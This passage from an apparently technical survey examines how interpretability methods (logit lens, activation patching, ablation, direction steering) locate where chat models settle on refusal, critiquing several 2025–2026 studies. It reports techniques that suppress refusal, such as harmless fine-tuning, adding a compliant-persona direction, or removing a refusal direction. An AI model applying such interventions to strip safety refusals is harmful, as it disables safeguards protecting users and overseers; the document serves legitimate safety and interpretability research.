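At layer 14, the lens still ranks compliance above refusal, but the hidden state is already enough to make the model refuse. The refusal only becomes readable through the lens at layer 16.

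Only the shape of the rise between the two ends of such a curve is informative, because the ends are the same for any pair of prompts. Before layer 1, the state at the last position comes from the same template token in both prompts, so swapping it has no effect. After the last layer, that state alone determines the scores for the first word, so swapping it transfers those scores completely.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give too much weight to the result of patching at the final layer. They compared a safety-trained model with the same model after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, which made it comply with many harmful requests. The logit lens showed that refusal words still rose in the fine-tuned model, but compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. The researchers call this evidence observational, and they also patched between the two models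 on the same prompts. Copying the original model's last-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, and they conclude that the final layer's computation is the dominant cause.

However, the last-layer state includes everything that earlier layers wrote, so copying it would restore nearly all of the margin no matter where the damage occurred. The missing 3.1% probably reflects small changes that fine-tuning made to the final normalization and unembedding matrix. Copying only what the last layer adds would test the conclusion.

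### Where the signal sits in Llama-2-7B-Chat

*Refusal mechanisms* applies patching to the matched prompts about making bombs and pies. Two of the results were predictable. Swapping the state at the object's position in early layers had a large effect because it effectively replaced "pie" with "bomb". Swapping the state at the last position in late layers changed the output directly.

The informative result came from layers 5 to 15, at the first token of the marker that closes the user's turn. When the researchers swapped the state there at layer 9, the model refused to explain how to make a pie "or any other harmful or illegal item". The refusal still mentioned pies, so the swap had transferred the harmfulness of the bomb request but not its topic. A lens at the last prompt position would not show this signal until attention copied it there.

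*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other models, where refusal forms mostly at the token just after the phrase that makes a request harmful. A search of the early layers therefore needs to cover several token positions.

Training also changes the result, so a causal layer found in one version of a model may not carry over to another. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse, then patched each layer using 256 pairs of prompts. The effect always peaked in late layers, but how it built up across the layers depended on the method. The important components differed too. In Llama, an attention head at layer 30 had the dominant effect after ordinary fine-tuning, and it worked against refusal. After training on written safety reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 had the dominant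 effect, and it promoted refusal.

### Ablating a component

Patching a component's output from a refused prompt into an answered one tests whether the component is sufficient to produce refusal. To test whether it is necessary, the researcher disables it on a refused prompt by replacing its output with zero, its average output, or its output on an answered prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the last method because it changes only what differs between the two prompts.

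A component can pass one test and fail the other. If either of two heads can trigger refusal alone, switching one on causes it, but switching one off doesn't prevent it. If refusal needs both heads, the results are reversed.

Llama-2-7B-Chat behaves like the first case. *Refusal mechanisms* identifies six attention heads in layers 5 to 10. Copying their outputs from the harmful prompts made the model add warnings about illegal ingredients to its answer about pies, and doubling the strength of those outputs made it refuse outright. But disabling the heads on harmful prompts did not stop the model from refusing, so it must have other ways of producing a refusal.

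*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found even smaller effects from single heads. Copying one head's output from an answered prompt changed at most 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests, and the few changes came from late layers. None of the 15 heads tested changed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. Like the WMDP head ablation described earlier, these results suggest that no single head controls the refusal.

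### Adding a direction, and controls of the same size

A researcher can also change a single direction. With a unit vector $r$ for the refusal direction, the two basic interventions are

$$h' = h + \alpha r \quad\text{(addition)}, \qquad h' = h - (r\cdot h)\,r \quad\text{(removal)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Any large enough change can disrupt a model, so each experiment needs a control that changes the state by the same amount in an unrelated way.

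When the refusal direction is added, the usual control is to add a random vector of equal length. Removal is harder to match. Epifantsev and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.34 between the refusal direction and Llama-3.1-8B's state on clearly harmful prompts, so removing that direction would subtract a vector about 34% as long as the state. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so removing it changes the state about 20 times less. A fair control subtracts a random vector as long as the one the real intervention removes.

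Several random vectors are better than one because they show how much the effect varies by chance. A difference vector between two harmless topics, scaled to the same length, is a stricter control, since most random directions may have little effect on later layers. The equivalent control for patching is to swap states between two prompts that the model answered. Rana also ran the code with no replacement and checked that the output stayed exactly the same.

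Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, show how much the design of these tests matters. They added a direction for a compliant persona at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, which reduced refusals from 97.4% to 1.6% of 313 harmful prompts. They then removed the persona direction at different layers:

| Direction removed | Layer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 18 | 1.9% |
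| Persona | 20 | 96.8% |
| Persona | 22 | 85.9% |
| Persona | 24 | 49.8% |
| Random | 22 | 1.6% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona blocks refusal in the late layers, after the model has computed it. But the results at layers 18 and 20 follow almost automatically from the setup, because removal at layer 18 comes before the addition and removal at layer 20 cancels it immediately. The results at layers 22 and 24 are more informative. Removal helped less the later it came, which suggests that the persona had already affected other parts of the model. The random control is weak because removing the random direction took away far less than removing the persona direction.

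### What would confirm or refute a commitment layer

"The model commits at layer 16" is testable once it has a precise meaning. Suppose it means that the state at the last prompt position settles the outcome at layer 16 and not before. The experiments then make different predictions:

| Experiment | Supports layer 16 | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the last-position state at layer 12 | Little effect | The reply already changes from answer to refusal |
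| Swap the last-position state at layer 16 | The reply changes in both directions | Little effect until a later layer |
| Stop the last position from attending to earlier tokens after layer 16 | The model still refuses | The refusal disappears |
| Remove the refusal direction only before, or only after, layer 16 | Only the earlier removal changes the reply | The later removal works just as well |
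| Make control changes of the same size | Little effect | Similar effects to the real intervention |

The experiments should measure complete replies as well as the margin. A swap after the last layer directly affects only the first word, because no later layer can pass the change on to other positions. Whether the rest of the reply changes too depends on how strongly the first word influences it.

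According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), strong evidence for a proposed mechanism combines several findings: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the mechanism preserves it, and the effect also appears on new examples. For a commitment layer, the new examples should include jailbreaks and harmless requests with alarming words. No published study appears to have run all these tests on a commitment layer for refusal found with a lens.

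### Early detection and late refusal in gpt-oss-20b

COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) compares the layers at which gpt-oss-20b, a 24-layer model, recognizes harmful content, settles on refusal, and responds to interventions. Probes distinguished harmful from harmless content with 91% accuracy by layer 7, but refusal did not consolidate until about layer 20. Interventions worked best at about layers 12 to 17, where they could both suppress and induce refusals. They had no effect at the last layer.

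COAI Research's summary attributes the layer 7 result to probes but doesn't name the readout used for the layer 20 result, so the latter isn't directly comparable with a commitment layer from a logit lens or a tuned lens. The 13-layer gap may also partly reflect how the two results were measured, because the probes may have picked up alarming vocabulary.

The intervention results are more useful because they don't depend on when refusal becomes readable. They suggest that the middle layers influence the outcome most, before the refusal is firmly established. If so, intervening only at layer 20, where the decision appeared to happen, would be too late.

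COAI Research says the intervention fails at the last layer because that layer reverses much of the safety signal. A simpler explanation may be that a direction from the middle of the model needs later layers to turn it into words, and none remain after the last one. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, however, copying the whole last-layer state had almost the maximum effect. Interventions at the last layer can therefore succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to which layers determine whether the model refuses.

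The study also found features that were active only on harmful prompts. Removing them eliminated refusal, but adding them to harmless prompts did nothing. They were necessary for refusal but not sufficient, the opposite of the six heads in Llama-2.

### Layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B

A 2026 replication of Arditi and colleagues' refusal-direction experiment tested each layer of Llama-3.1-8B separately. Removing the direction at layer 12 turned more refusals into answers than removing it at any other single layer. Removing the layer 12 direction throughout the model also worked. But removing each layer's own direction worked about equally well, and skipping layer 12 in that procedure made no difference. The replication concludes that refusal is spread redundantly across the layers, so no single layer is essential.

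The last step is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems. The residual stream carries layer 12's output to layer 13, where the procedure removes the signal if the two layers' directions are similar. In that case, skipping layer 12 leaves its contribution in place for only one layer. Blocking only what layer 12 adds would better test whether the model needs that layer.

Epifantsev and colleagues saw the probability of "I" rise from about layer 11 to layer 25 in the same model, so layer 12 is close to the start of that rise. This fits the idea that the middle layers control a refusal and later layers produce its wording. In Nguyen and colleagues' versions of Llama-3.1-8B, however, the patching effect was lowest at layer 12 under two of the three training methods. Those versions had different safety training, and patching replaced more than one direction, so the results don't directly conflict.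 They show that which layer matters most depends on the intervention.

In the much smaller Qwen 1.8B, Arditi found that removing the refusal direction only between about layers 14 and 17 was about as effective as removing it at every layer. Removing it only before or only after that range had little effect. The weak effect after layer 17 suggests that the model had already used the direction by then. The same before-and-after comparison could test a commitment layer found with a lens.

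### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

An intervention can also change a refusal for the wrong reason, by changing the model's representation of whether the request is harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal by comparing the states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt.

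The most informative requests were harmful ones that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the model's states for these requests grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the prompt they grouped by whether the model refused it.

The causal test added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same direction made the model refuse ordinary requests.

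It is less certain that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged. "No" was both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word suited to refusing, so the direction may have favoured "No" regardless of the model's judgement. Having the model answer with neutral labels, such as "A" and "B", would distinguish between these explanations.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that harmfulness directions vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal largely intact. *HARC* (2026) builds on this distinction with a training method that links the two signals, so that a model is more likely to refuse requests it represents as harmful.

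Because of this separation, patching at the end of the instruction could restore refusal by changing the model's judgement of harm, while patching at the last prompt position could restore it without changing that judgement. Asking the model the question about harm, with neutral labels, would help distinguish these two cases.

### Whether one direction is enough

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction could control refusal in each of 13 chat models. COAI Research found that a single direction produced almost the full effect of its interventions in gpt-oss-20b. Critics accept that one direction can have a large effect but dispute whether it is the whole mechanism.

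*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for other directions that control refusal. The researchers required that removing one direction barely affect how strongly the model represents the others, which is stricter than requiring the directions to be at right angles. They found several directions that each had a much larger effect than random vectors, although the effect weakened as the search continued. This could mean that the model has a limited number of independent directions, or that the search became harder with each added constraint.

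*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares the directions for 11 kinds of refusal. They typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased the refusal. Random controls had much weaker effects. Removing a direction based on one kind of refusal usually transferred poorly to a mixed set of requests, while removing one based on all 11 kinds had a broad effect.

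These results are consistent if many refusals share a component but also have parts of their own. One direction can then be enough to induce refusal even if other components also sustain it. So if removing a single direction at a proposed commitment layer has no effect, that is weak evidence against that layer.

### Weaker effects in reasoning models

In a reasoning model, the text the model has already written also influences whether it refuses. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. Changing the model's internal state along a refusal direction reversed only 39% to 43% of the refusals when its original reasoning was held fixed. The effect was considerably larger when the model could write new reasoning, which fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that different reasoning can lead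 to opposite outcomes on the same prompt.

For a model that reasons in text before answering, a causal test has to specify whether that reasoning stays fixed. If the model can rewrite it, an intervention at layer 12 may change the answer indirectly, by changing the reasoning many tokens earlier. That would not show that layer 12 determines the answer at the position where the lens reads it.

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* gives an even clearer example of a direction that distinguishes prompts well but doesn't reliably control the model's response. In gpt-oss-120b, the refusal direction separated the two kinds of prompt better than two other directions did, but steering along it was unreliable and left the model deliberating endlessly. Steering gave better control in the smaller gpt-oss-20b, though this may depend partly on the prompt format, because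 COAI Research found that interventions on that model were much less effective with the standard chat template.

### States the model would never reach by itself

An intervention may put a model into a state that no real prompt produces, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally refuses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is common. Suppose that natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The paper also measures such shifts with three widely used intervention methods.

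Some shifts have no effect because later layers ignore them. Others activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, and these can even produce the result the researcher expected. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen when a researcher swaps a single direction. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 on harmful requests and −1 on harmless ones, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate is always 0, although a later layer would refuse if it were positive. The states are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Swapping their components along the diagonal direction (1, 1) turns the harmless state into (0, 1), and the model refuses. Neither coordinate causes refusal on real prompts, so the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the swapped direction does.

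An intervention that puts the model in an unnatural state can also stop it from refusing without making it comply. When Zhong and Li added the persona direction to Llama-3.1-8B, refusals almost vanished, but 56.2% of the replies were degenerate and only 42.2% bypassed the refusal. Counting every non-refusal as compliance would have more than doubled the apparent effect. Each experiment should therefore report degenerate replies separately.

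*reward-lens* (2026) describes software that checks patched states against ordinary ones. It computes the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)},$$

where $a$ is the patched activation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of normal activations. The default is to flag distances above 2, but that cutoff would be too low for a complete residual-stream vector. With 4,096 coordinates, an ordinary state from a Gaussian distribution has a distance of about √4,096, or 64. Measuring the distances of new, unmodified prompts gives a better cutoff.

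### Layers that compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another often compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda, citing that work, put the compensation at about 70%. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 2 logits to the refusal margin would lower the margin by only 0.6.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads in several model families. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Part of it came from the final normalization, which can rescale the remaining contributions when a component is removed. The three-token example in the logit lens section showed this rescaling, even though no later layer reacted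 to the removal.

Compensation also occurs in refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found refusal-related features that stayed inactive until the researchers suppressed earlier ones.

A failed ablation at layer 16 could therefore mean that the layer doesn't matter or that later layers replaced what it did. Direct logit attribution can help distinguish these cases. The researcher computes how much each later attention and MLP part adds to the refusal margin in the normal run and after the ablation, dividing by the normal run's final root mean square both times. If the later parts add more after the ablation, they are compensating. If their contributions stay the same and the model still refuses, the ablated component probably had little effect on that prompt.
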